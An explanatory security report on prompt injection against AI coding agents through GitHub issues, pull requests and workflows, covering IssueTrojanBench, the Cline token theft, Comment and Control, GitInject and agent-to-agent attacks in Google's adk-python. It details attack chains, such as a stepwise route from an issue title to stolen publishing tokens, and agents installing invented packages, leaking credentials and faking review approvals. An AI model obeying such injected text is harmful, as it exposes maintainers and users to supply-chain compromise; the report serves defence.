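Real attackers have tried similar things. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments, 39 were in the text of issues, typically after a plausible bug report or small request. Distrusting new accounts would not have helped much. The attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old.

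All 43 attacks used HTML comments, which Copilot's coding agent never receives. When the researchers replayed the attacks with the comments removed, no model carried them out. But HTML comments were the only hiding place the researchers searched in issues and pull requests, so they would have missed an attack hidden the way Trail of Bits hid its instructions.

A maintainer who finds hidden text can't assume it is an attack. Nakibly and Babo also found harmless plans written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers. One, in a pull request to pandas-stubs, a companion project to the data library pandas, described how to split the work into five smaller pull requests. Hiding it still meant that people and agents reviewing the same pull request read different text. If hiding such plans becomes normal, maintainers will have less reason to be suspicious when an agent does something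 they can't explain from the visible page.

The owner of a repository can also be the attacker. In June 2026, one account posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. Hidden text in the issue required any agent working on it to first follow the account and star all its repositories. The targets were developers who send their agents to fix other people's bugs. The attempt was real, but the harm was small. Even so, those developers would have been giving their agents a task from someone they didn't know.

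### Devin and RoguePilot

An issue can also become the task for coding agents other than Copilot's. In April 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, using his own account, tested Devin with an issue he had planted. The issue led Devin to a web page Rehberger controlled, and Devin then downloaded and ran a program that gave him remote control of the agent's machine. Copilot's firewall would probably have blocked a page on an unfamiliar site, though the Trail of Bits attack didn't need such a page.

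RoguePilot, the Codespaces flaw that The Hacker News reported in February 2026, worked even if nobody had assigned the issue to an agent. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue's page, the Copilot agent in that workspace immediately received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security showed that instructions hidden in the description could make Copilot leak the workspace's access token. That token can usually read and change the repository, so an attacker could use it to take over the repository.

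The misplaced trust was built into the product, which treated opening a workspace as a request to act on the issue. A developer might open one to find out whether a strange report is genuine. Orca recommends that companies stop prompting agents automatically in this way and limit what the tokens can do.

Orca describes HTML comments as the way to hide such instructions, although GitHub removes these comments for its coding agent. A maintainer therefore can't assume that one Copilot product has the same protections as another.

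Even with RoguePilot fixed, a developer can misjudge how an agent will read an issue thread. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an issue. An attacker posts a comment containing text that the model mistakes for a separate comment by the maintainer. The agent then runs the attacker's command on the developer's machine.

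In that attack, the developer had asked the agent to follow the maintainer's advice. The attacker only had to mislead the model about who gave the advice, so training the model to ignore orders in comments may not be enough. Copilot's coding agent would not receive the attacker's comment, because GitHub withholds outsiders' comments from it.

### How often agents follow malicious issues

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how often coding agents act on malicious requests in an issue or in material connected with it. The researchers made 696 malicious variants of six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy (for symbolic mathematics) and requests (for fetching web pages).

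Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* tested each variant on six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents were Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and the models were OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The agent carried out the unsafe action, which counted as a success for the attacker, in 2,776 runs (66.5%).

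The variants covered four types of unsafe action. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gives the rates:

| Category | What the attacker asks for | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain poisoning | Install an invented package whose name resembles a real one | 96.6% |
| Configuration poisoning | Change an instruction file or settings to turn off approval prompts | 84.7% |
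| Persistent execution hooks | Create a hidden script that contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
| Resource exhaustion | Write a script that starts more than 10,000 parallel tasks | 24.9% |

The four rates average 66.5%, so the categories seem to have had equal weight. The overall figure therefore depends on which categories the researchers chose, and would have been nearly 97% with only the package requests.

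A count of unsafe actions doesn't account for those a reviewer might catch before a merge, such as a change to a settings file. Review is less useful against a malicious package, which can run its own code when the agent installs it. The attacker may have used the agent's access before the pull request is opened.

The high rate for packages also has an innocent explanation. Fixing an issue often requires a new package, and these agents were told to deal with the issue. An agent that refused every package an issue mentioned would fail at much of its ordinary work. The agents' mistake was to trust the issue's author about which packages are safe. An agent could treat the issue as good evidence that something is broken and still check any package against a list the project controls.

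The attacks in IssueTrojanBench fitted the task better than those in *GitInject*, which may explain why they succeeded so much more often. In *GitInject*, most attacks in the text of an issue or pull request failed. A model can learn to ignore instructions unrelated to its job, but it has more trouble ignoring ones that look like part of the job.

Attacks in ordinary text succeeded 72.2% of the time, whether or not a person could have seen the instructions. Attacks in descriptions attached to images succeeded only 16.7% of the time. Hiding the text therefore mainly helps an attacker get past the maintainer. If the maintainer skims the issue or doesn't recognise an invented package name, a visible request is enough.

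### Which part of the agent refused

In the other 1,400 runs, the agent did not carry out the unsafe action. Vaughan attributes 82.9% of these rejections to explicit refusals by the model. The remaining 17.1% came from the agent treating the source of the text as untrustworthy, mostly when that source was an image description. He credits none to the agent frameworks, the software around the model that gives it tools and enforces permissions. Singh and colleagues are slightly more cautious in their abstract, attributing rejection "almost entirely" to the models. The difference may come from how one classifies decisions about untrusted sources.

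The results for each combination support the same conclusion:

| Model | Codex Desktop | Cursor | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 73.6% (inferred) | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | | 41.1% | 41.1% |

Vaughan doesn't list a figure for the sixth combination, but subtracting the other five from the total leaves 512 unsafe runs, the same number as for GPT-5.4 in Codex Desktop. Changing the model in Cursor from GPT-5.3 Codex to Sonnet 4.6 halved the success rate, while changing the agent and keeping the same model had no effect.

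That exact agreement is also a reason for caution. Models usually vary from one run to the next, so identical totals for all three would be surprising if the 696 variants were independent tests. Translating the text, adding capitals or changing the font had no measurable effect, which suggests that many variants were near-copies and that the outcome depended on a few features they shared. If so, the experiment provides much less evidence than 4,176 independent runs would.

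Sonnet 4.6 refused every request for a persistent hook or a resource-exhausting script, but complied with most of the package and configuration requests. It seems to have judged how dangerous an action looked rather than who was asking. This is effective against a script that plainly sends data to a stranger, but less effective against a malicious package, because installing it looks the same as installing a safe one.

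### Beyond two repositories

Promptfoo warns against using the 66.5% figure as a rate for real issues or to rank the companies. The researchers used one task prompt and particular versions of the agents, and no independent reproduction is documented. SymPy and requests are also well-known Python libraries. A project that installs packages only from its own approved collection could get a very different result.

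The tests did not include Copilot's coding agent. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) points out that they also left out Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, which can run with stricter limits. The finding that frameworks stopped nothing therefore applies only to the three products as configured in the tests, and doesn't show that no framework can stop these attacks.

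Some controls should work whatever the agent decides, even if it doesn't recognise an attack. Daniel Vaughan recommends running Codex CLI without network access when it works on issues, so that an attempt to download a package fails. He also recommends blocking changes to instruction files and settings, which would stop the configuration attacks.

Cutting off the network also blocks legitimate installations. Vaughan found no way to make Codex CLI allow a known testing package while refusing an invented one. A maintainer can reduce the problem by installing the project's normal dependencies before the agent starts and deciding separately whether to allow any new one. A firewall that still allows access to the public package index would not prevent an agent from installing a malicious package published there.

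The difference between models and the weakness against plausible package requests are likely to hold in other repositories, because they don't depend much on what the SymPy or requests libraries do. The percentages are much less likely to carry over.

### When another agent wrote the issue

In September 2026, someone tried to get a backdoor into Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. Nakibly and Babo found a request for a new command with hidden text attached, in which the requester asked the agent to make the command secretly give them a million points whenever anyone used it. The attempt may not have succeeded.

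The problem could arise whether or not the bot was an AI agent, because the bot passed on a stranger's words in an issue that the project's own software had created. A triage agent that turns support messages into issues would do the same, and the maintainer might reasonably regard its issues as internal work.

When a maintainer assigns such an issue to a coding agent, the assignment shows that someone with write access wants an agent to work on the problem. The co-author credit on Copilot's commits records that decision. The assignment doesn't show that the issue describes the problem accurately, that the proposed fix is right, or that the visible text is everything the coding agent will receive. If an agent made the assignment using the maintainer's credentials, a person may never have looked at the issue.

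Agents often add detail to the problems they report. Suppose a user of a date library writes only that some dates in March are wrong. An agent files an issue blaming the leap-year check and recommending a particular package to replace it. The maintainer knows that March dates are wrong and assigns the issue for that reason. The coding agent receives the complaint, the diagnosis and the recommendation together, and the assignment doesn't indicate that the maintainer checked only the complaint.

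This can go wrong without an attacker. The first agent may have got the package's name wrong, and the coding agent may install whatever exists under that wrong name. The results for invented packages in IssueTrojanBench suggest that a coding agent would often go ahead with the installation.

An agent that rewrites a report can also make an attack easier to spot. If it summarises the report in plain text, any formatting that hides text is lost, and the maintainer can see any instruction that survives. But the coding agent may follow a visible instruction just as readily, so this helps only if the maintainer reads the summary carefully. The summary is also posted under a more trusted name, so it can get past a filter that would have withheld a stranger's own comment.

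The maintainer can make the assignment more meaningful by writing a new description of the task. For the date library, this could be a two-line issue giving a date that fails and the result the library should return, without the triage agent's theory or the stranger's original text. This takes longer than clicking "assign", and the maintainer has to reproduce the bug first, but the coding agent then starts from something a person has checked, and anyone can use the failing date to test the fix.

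## The Cline compromise and agents that any outsider can start

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editors or from the command line. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, an unknown attacker published a new version of its command-line program, cline@2.3.0, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker used one of Cline's publishing tokens, which they had most likely stolen through an AI triage agent that anyone with a GitHub account could start by posting an issue.

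According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the attacker left the program itself unchanged from the previous version and added only a script that ran during installation and put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads, though it isn't clear how many people that represents, since automated systems download packages too. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but Cline took about eight hours to replace it.

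A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). But an installation script can run any command the user can. The damage stayed small because of what the attacker chose to install, and no safeguard limited that choice.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

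Cline added the triage workflow on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude through Anthropic's component for GitHub Actions and put the issue's title in the prompt. Cline configured the workflow to respond to any GitHub user and to let Claude run shell commands. Rizwan concedes that this effectively gave every GitHub user a shell on the runner.

Writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could get from there to Cline's releases:

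1. The attacker posts an issue with a title that leads Claude to install a package, and the package runs the attacker's code on the runner.
2. That code replaces files in the repository's cache, where workflows keep downloaded files to save time on later runs.
3. Cline's nightly release workflow loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code again.
4. This time the code can copy the tokens that the workflow uses to publish Cline.

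Cline had limited the triage job's access token to reading the code and writing to issues, so an attacker could not have published anything with the token alone. But on GitHub, any workflow that runs on a repository's default branch can write to that branch's cache, even if the workflow file never mentions caching. The triage job, which read text from strangers, could therefore change cached files that the release workflow relied on.

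The nightly tokens also worked for ordinary releases. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary versions. Khan warned that an attacker could therefore send malicious code to millions of developers through the extension, but the actual attacker published only the command-line program.

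The attack needed only one agent, because ordinary programs could carry out the remaining steps once Claude had installed the package. A review agent checking Cline's pull requests would have found nothing, because the attacker did not change the source code. Cline audited its commits and found no unauthorised ones.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan demonstrated the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many there were. He had already published a tool called Cacheract that automates the second step, and he had used the technique in other disclosures. He doesn't report trying the second step on Cline.

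The evidence about the attacker is less direct. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of Cacheract. He concluded that someone had probably altered the cache, but he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the triage workflow. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published his findings and then used the same weakness against the triage agent. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry says only that the attacker "reportedly" did so. The triage workflow is still the most likely route, because any stranger could use it and the later failures fit the chain that Khan described.

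Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January, then followed up by email and wrote to Cline's chief executive, but got no useful reply. He made it public on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page Cline used to check the result showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

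The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token. It had missed one, which the attacker used six days later, more than a week after the triage workflow was removed. Removing a vulnerable agent stops new thefts but doesn't revoke tokens that have already been copied.

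Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now comes with a signed record of the commit and workflow run that produced it. The Endor Labs researcher advises users to watch for releases where this record suddenly disappears. A missing record would expose a package published with a stolen token, but a release workflow that had loaded altered files would sign the bad package too. Cline closed that route by no longer using the cache in its release workflows.

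### Comment and Control

Two months later, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak credentials after reading text on GitHub. He called the attack "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hacked machines. In this attack the channel is GitHub, where the attacker posts instructions and collects the stolen credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him.

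Guan's own account, which is available in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes three demonstrations:

| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the credentials appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A public comment on the issue |
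| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | A file in Copilot's pull request |

In each case, the vendor had put credentials on the same machine as an agent that read outsiders' text and could run commands. That machine usually has to hold some credential, because the agent needs a key to reach its model. But the Claude agent didn't need unrestricted commands to review a pull request, and Anthropic's component hadn't limited the agent's tools.

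An outsider could start the first two agents without anyone's help if the repository allowed it. For the attack on Claude, the repository needed a trigger such as `pull_request_target`, which gives outside pull requests access to secrets. For Copilot, a maintainer first had to assign it the issue.

Copilot was also the best protected of the three. GitHub removes credentials from the environment in which Copilot runs commands, scans its changes for secrets before they leave the machine, and restricts its internet access with a firewall. Guan got four credentials past all three protections. Other programs on the machine still held credentials, the scan looked only for credentials in recognisable forms, and the firewall had to let Copilot send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

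Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment. According to GitHub's documentation and an August 2025 finding by Trail of Bits, GitHub already removed such comments, so it's unclear why his got through. The filter may have been missing from the route he used, or GitHub may have changed it between the two tests. Either way, maintainers shouldn't rely on the filter alone.

The vendors took the reports seriously enough to pay for them, but their responses varied:

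- Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It told Guan that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added a warning to the documentation and blocked the command he had used. Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information, so he recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not.
- Google paid $1,337.
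- GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan sent more evidence, and GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It called the exposure a known limitation of the design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

None of the three published a security advisory or listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* (Microsoft owns GitHub). Users who had pinned their workflows to an older version got no notice that they should update. Despite its delays, Cline did publish an advisory about its bad release, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces it.

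### Attacks on live workflows

Khan and Guan each showed that particular attacks worked. In *GitInject*, first published in June 2026, Isbarov and colleagues tested more products and also recorded attacks that failed. They ran eleven attacks on five live workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. They used the vendors' published configurations, but changed the Gemini workflow's trigger so that outside pull requests could reach its secrets.

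Every product failed against at least one serious attack. The table counts attacks that worked out of those tried:

| Attacker's goal | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steal a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Make the reviewer miss a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | |
| List private repositories | 0 of 1 | | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

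The Cline column refers to a workflow that Cline offers to other projects, which the researchers tested with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. The attack that runs up the owner's bill barely needs prompt injection. A stranger submits a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks for a long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, each pull request would cost the owner up to $1.11, so even a hundred of them would only be a nuisance.

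Most of the successful attacks on credentials and reviews used instruction files in the attacker's pull request. To test whether the file made the difference, the researchers put the same text in the pull request's description. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the attack worked through the file and failed through the description. Two of the instruction-file attacks on Claude also worked every time on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, the attack on a credential also worked every time from the description, so the resistance seen on GitHub may depend partly on how the platform presents the text to the model.

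The researchers also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and ran the new versions against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All those in instruction files succeeded, and all those in descriptions failed. This makes it less likely that the original attacks failed because of unlucky wording.

Khan and Guan nevertheless succeeded with Claude through titles, perhaps because they tested different products and model versions. What they asked for probably mattered too. One attack in *GitInject* used an issue to ask the agent, more or less openly, to post a credential, and the models refused. Khan used his title to ask the agent to install a package, the kind of request that agents rarely refused in *IssueTrojanBench*.

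### Why simulated tests missed real attacks

Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly used simulated tools, where the test software intercepts the agent's commands and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such simulators with GitHub on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attacks succeeded on GitHub in 14 of these. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators, predicted only 4 of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success in 8 of the 55 failures. The other two predicted that every attack would fail.

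The simulators lacked runner details that decided the outcome. For example, the standard step that copies a repository onto a runner also saves the job's access token there. An agent on a real runner could find the token with a command that returned an empty result in simulation. The error rates are not a fair measure of simulators in general, because six of the ten attack tasks were chosen for their dependence on such details. Simulators could also be improved to include them.

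Live testing can also show that an alarming attack doesn't work for an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed one against an agent that repairs failing tests. An attacker would put instructions in a test's error message to make the agent move a release label, so that users downloaded unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub left out a piece of information that the workflow required. This protected the project regardless of how the agent would have responded, although whoever wrote the workflow may not have intended it as a defence.

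### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the job's access token on the runner | 5 | 6 |
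| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Start the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

The first defence is a free, one-line change that Isbarov and colleagues recommend even for projects without AI agents. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key for the model. Restricting tools prevented the thefts that needed shell commands, but it could not stop a reviewer from overlooking a flaw, since that requires no command.

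The trusted-authors defence scored perfectly because all nine attacks came from outsiders, whose pull requests it refuses to review. A malicious instruction file that someone had already merged would still reach the agent.

The last row understates how much that defence helps. An agent that can only advise cannot merge a bad change itself, which is valuable if a person reads the code before merging it. The defence scores badly because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the agent gave the wrong advice or leaked a credential.

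The researchers left attacks through issues out of this comparison, so it doesn't directly test the route Khan found. Still, his account shows which of these defences would have helped Cline. Not saving the token would have made no difference, because the attack went through the cache. Starting the agent only for trusted authors would have blocked the attack, but it would also have left the agent with few issues to triage. Removing the shell and the tools for changing files would have stopped the attack at its first step, while still letting Claude read and answer issues. Khan recommended this to Cline, which has said that any future triage automation will be read-only and have no shell.

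Many other projects need to make the same choice. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 ready-made workflow components that use AI and describes two ways outside text can cause harm. The text can reach an agent that has powerful tools, as at Cline, or the agent's answer can go into a script that runs afterwards. Suppose the date library's triage agent has no tools and only suggests a label, which a script then inserts into a shell command. A stranger who can influence the label's wording may still be able to run commands. Disclosures in August 2026 showed that AI vendors had made related mistakes in their own repositories.

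### Attacks that need no agent

A script can be unsafe in this way even without AI. Many workflows insert an issue title or branch name directly into a shell command. If that text contains shell code, the runner executes it. Security researchers call this script injection, and it was a familiar problem on GitHub before anyone connected a language model to a workflow.

The security company Radware reportedly found a campaign of this kind in September 2026, with 83 posts to 61 repositories, though those counts are unconfirmed. The attack relied on unsafe shell code in the workflows, so it would have worked just as well on a project without AI agents.

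Such workflows are common. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow vulnerable to script injection or with a dangerous trigger. It also describes hackerbot-claw, a campaign in which an attacker used AI to find and exploit unsafe workflows, and ran code in more than half of the targeted repositories. The attacker's use of AI doesn't mean that those repositories used AI agents too.

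Script injection is more dependable for the attacker than prompt injection, because a vulnerable shell command runs the attacker's code every time, while a model may refuse. Script injection is also much easier to fix. The maintainer can pass the title to the script as a variable, which a properly written script will always treat as plain text. A maintainer who replaces the script with an AI agent loses that option, and if the agent has a shell, text from a stranger can again end up running as commands on the runner.

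## A public agent that started a privileged one in Google's repository

In June 2026, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security reported to Google two weaknesses that let an outsider use one AI agent to command another. The attack at Cline needed only one agent, because ordinary programs carried out the other steps.

Both were in google/adk-python, the public repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Developers have downloaded ADK more than 90 million times, according to Xakep's *Researchers forced Google's AI agent to attack its own repository* (2026). The weaknesses were in the workflows Google used to manage the repository, not in ADK itself.

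### Two kinds of agent and the check between them

In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) divides the repository's agents into two classes. Public agents read whatever strangers posted. One of them, a triage agent, checked whether new pull requests followed the project's contribution guidelines. Its three tools let it read, label and comment on a pull request. An outsider who took full control of it could apparently do little more than make it post strange comments.

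The other agents were for maintainers only. When a maintainer wrote a pull request comment beginning "@gemini-cli", a workflow passed it to a Gemini agent as its prompt. The workflow first checked how GitHub labelled the comment's author and continued only if the label was owner, organisation member or collaborator.

The triage agent commented through an account called adk-bot. Google had set this up as an ordinary user account and made it a collaborator, so the agent's comments passed the check. The agent also posted with a personal access token, so its comments could start workflows.

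The check could establish that adk-bot had posted a command. It couldn't establish whether a stranger had caused adk-bot to post it.

Flutter, another Google project, has a version of the same workflow called *Gemini Dispatch*. It also checks that GitHub classifies the sender as a "User", which excludes GitHub Apps. That extra check would not have helped in adk-python, because adk-bot was a user account.

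An outside contributor noticed part of the problem at about the same time. In *security*, a pull request opened on 5 June, DevVaibhav07 (2026) proposed adding the author check to three of the public workflows so that strangers could no longer start them. This would have prevented the first of Lisichkin's attacks but, as at Cline, would have left the agent little to triage. DevVaibhav07 also described the check on the Gemini workflow as the correct pattern and did not propose changing that workflow's trust in adk-bot. adk-bot, labelled "Collaborator", replied to the pull request and asked for a testing plan.

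### A pull request that could falsify a review

Lisichkin wanted to know whether text in a stranger's pull request could lead adk-bot to post a command for Gemini. Another researcher had already got the triage agent to post text of their choosing in Google's repository. Lisichkin copied the setup into his own test project, using one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. The triage agent ignored his first attempts but complied once the request looked like a normal part of triage, as the results of *IssueTrojanBench* would suggest.

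The triage agent's comment then started the Gemini workflow. Google had meant to limit Gemini to GitHub's tool server, but the workflow's settings left Gemini's built-in tools unrestricted, including the one that runs shell commands. An attacker could therefore get Gemini to take the job's access token and use it for actions the tool server didn't offer.

That token could write to issues and pull requests but not change code, and Lisichkin at first considered it fairly weak. However, write access to issues includes editing other people's comments, and write access to pull requests includes submitting and dismissing reviews. The repository had also enabled the GitHub setting that lets workflows approve pull requests.

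Outsiders' pull requests in adk-python normally go through two people. A collaborator takes a first look, adds a "needs review" label and asks a member of the organisation to review the change. The member then approves and merges it. In Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker submits a real fix with malicious code mixed in and waits for that first look. A second pull request then carries the instructions for the agents, which rewrite the history of the first:

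| What really happened | What the discussion shows after the attack |
| --- | --- |
| A collaborator asked a member to review the change | The collaborator says the change looks good and asks Gemini to check it |
| Gemini did not review the change | The workflow's account reports that Gemini found no problems, and approves the change |
| The member has not reviewed it yet | The review request is gone and the label says "approved" |

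Lisichkin demonstrated the altered discussion in a test project, using his own accounts as the collaborator and the maintainer. This shows that the token could produce the false record, but he didn't test whether a real maintainer would believe it.

### An issue that could start the code-fixing agent

Within days of the first discovery, Google added workflows to the repository to run an agent built on Antigravity, its coding product. One workflow analysed new issues from outsiders and could post its analysis as adk-bot. Another started when an owner, member or collaborator commented `/adk-issue-fix`, and its agent wrote a fix and opened a pull request. The new workflows had the same weakness as the old ones, because a public agent again posted from an account that the privileged workflow trusted.

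A stranger could therefore write an issue that led the analysis agent to post the fix command. Because the command came from adk-bot, it passed the check and started the fixing agent. The fixing agent could also read the issue's title, body and comments, so the attacker could try to instruct it too.

The fixing agent's job held adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key and the key to a service account (an account for programs) on Google Cloud. To contain the agent, Google allowed only commands that began with `gh` or `git`, the command-line programs for GitHub and for managing code. But Git can run other programs, and nothing restricted which files the agent could write, so a permitted command could run an attacker's code. Even without that, an attacker could inject an instruction that made the agent use `gh` or `git` to change things on GitHub as adk-bot, because both programs acted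 with adk-bot's token.

Lisichkin's video shows the whole attack, from a malicious issue to a personal access token arriving on a server he controlled. The Hacker News asked Pillar where it had run the demonstration and which credentials it had accessed, but Pillar had not replied by publication.

The damage the real credentials could have done is also uncertain. Lisichkin thinks adk-bot's token was probably the older, classic type, but public information doesn't show what the token permitted or whether it could push code to the main branch. The workflow file requested permission to write code, but only for the built-in token, which the job didn't use. Google told Pillar that the service account could use Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, and belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. Google didn't disclose the account's other permissions.

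According to The Hacker News, the analysis workflow gave its own agent the same credentials, so an attacker might have been able to steal them without starting the fixing agent. The check on the fix command therefore probably protected less than it seemed to. Pillar describes the public agents as low-privileged. That fits the triage agent, which had three tools, but the analysis agent was low-privileged only in the sense that Google intended it to do less.

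Pillar found no compromised ADK releases and no sign that anyone had used either attack for real. It also gave Google a log of other people's attempts to inject instructions into the repository's agents. Some may have been researchers, but outsiders were clearly already testing what the agents would do.

Pillar's report calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. The weak configuration was in production, but Lisichkin tested the first attack in a copy, and it isn't clear where he ran the second. The evidence better supports the more modest claim in *I'll just call you*, his poster for the security conference DEF CON, that this was "one of the first documented agent-to-agent paths" towards a potential compromise.

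### Whether a person still had to merge

In a patch dated 9 June, Google deleted the analysis and fixing workflows and a third that analysed pull requests. Google said they processed untrusted text while holding broad repository credentials. The Hacker News found on 4 August that all three were gone. Google also said it had hardened the repository in response to the first report, but gave no details.

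Google paid no bounty for the first report. Its panel said a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious pull request, and that it doesn't reward supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving someone. Google listed Lisichkin on its honourable mentions page instead. For the second report, Google judged the impact reduced because code goes through an internal import and another review before it reaches the codebase. Pillar was still waiting for a decision on that bounty when it published.

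Google is right that the first attack needed a person to act, since the stolen token could neither push nor merge code. But the attack was designed to mislead that person. A maintainer might have caught the malicious code by reading it carefully, but maintainers with many pull requests have good reason to rely on the discussion, which would have shown a colleague's endorsement and an approval from Gemini. The additional internal review would help most if the second reviewer read the code without relying on the same false discussion.

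Lisichkin agrees that such safeguards worked, and credits branch protection and required human review with stopping a fabricated approval from leading to a merge. The disagreement is mainly about how serious it is that an outsider could fabricate the approval at all.

Whether the second attack needed a merge depends on the attacker's goal. To get malicious code into ADK, an attacker would normally have needed one, because the fixing agent was designed to push to a fork and open a pull request. If adk-bot's token could push to the main branch, the attacker could have skipped the merge, and Google's internal import would have been the remaining barrier.

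An attacker could have stolen the credentials while the job was running, without needing a merge. With adk-bot's token, the attacker could then have posted directly as a collaborator and passed the same author checks without persuading the public agent again.

An attacker can also use a stolen cloud credential outside the repository. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a separate weakness in the component Google publishes for running Gemini in workflows. Starting from a public issue, Pillar's researchers obtained Editor access to a Google Cloud project. Nobody has shown that adk-python's service account had that much access, but a rule about merging code wouldn't have limited what the account could do.

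### The confused deputy

In this kind of fault, which computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory containing a system's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler saved it there, destroying the records.

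In adk-python, adk-bot was the deputy. The account and its label were genuine, and it was allowed to start the privileged agents, but an outsider could get it to do so by putting a request in an issue or pull request.

An ordinary program can avoid the problem by checking each request against the permissions of the person who made it. Hardy's compiler could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file. This is much harder for an AI agent, because nobody can reliably determine whether its operator's instructions or a stranger's text led it to write a particular sentence. The cautious approach is to trust an agent's comment no more than the least trusted text the agent read before writing it. By that standard, a comment adk-bot wrote after reading a stranger's issue should have been trusted no more than a comment from the stranger.

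The same fault can let an agent's mistake lead to an unauthorised action. A triage agent with collaborator status could misdiagnose a bug and post the fix command itself. The coding agent would then start work even though no maintainer had accepted the diagnosis.

### Claude Code's action trusted bots too

Anthropic's component for running Claude Code in workflows also had a flaw that came from trusting bot accounts. By default, only users with write access were supposed to be able to start it, but RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that its permission check accepted any GitHub App. The check treated every app as approved by the repository's administrators, but anyone can create an app and use it to open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. Google's check correctly recognised adk-bot as a collaborator but couldn't detect that it was acting for a stranger,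 whereas Anthropic's accepted a bot that the stranger owned. Anthropic's fix rejects GitHub Apps by default and requires an account that GitHub classifies as a user. This closes the hole RyotaK found, but an agent using an ordinary user account with write access, as adk-bot may have done, would presumably still pass.

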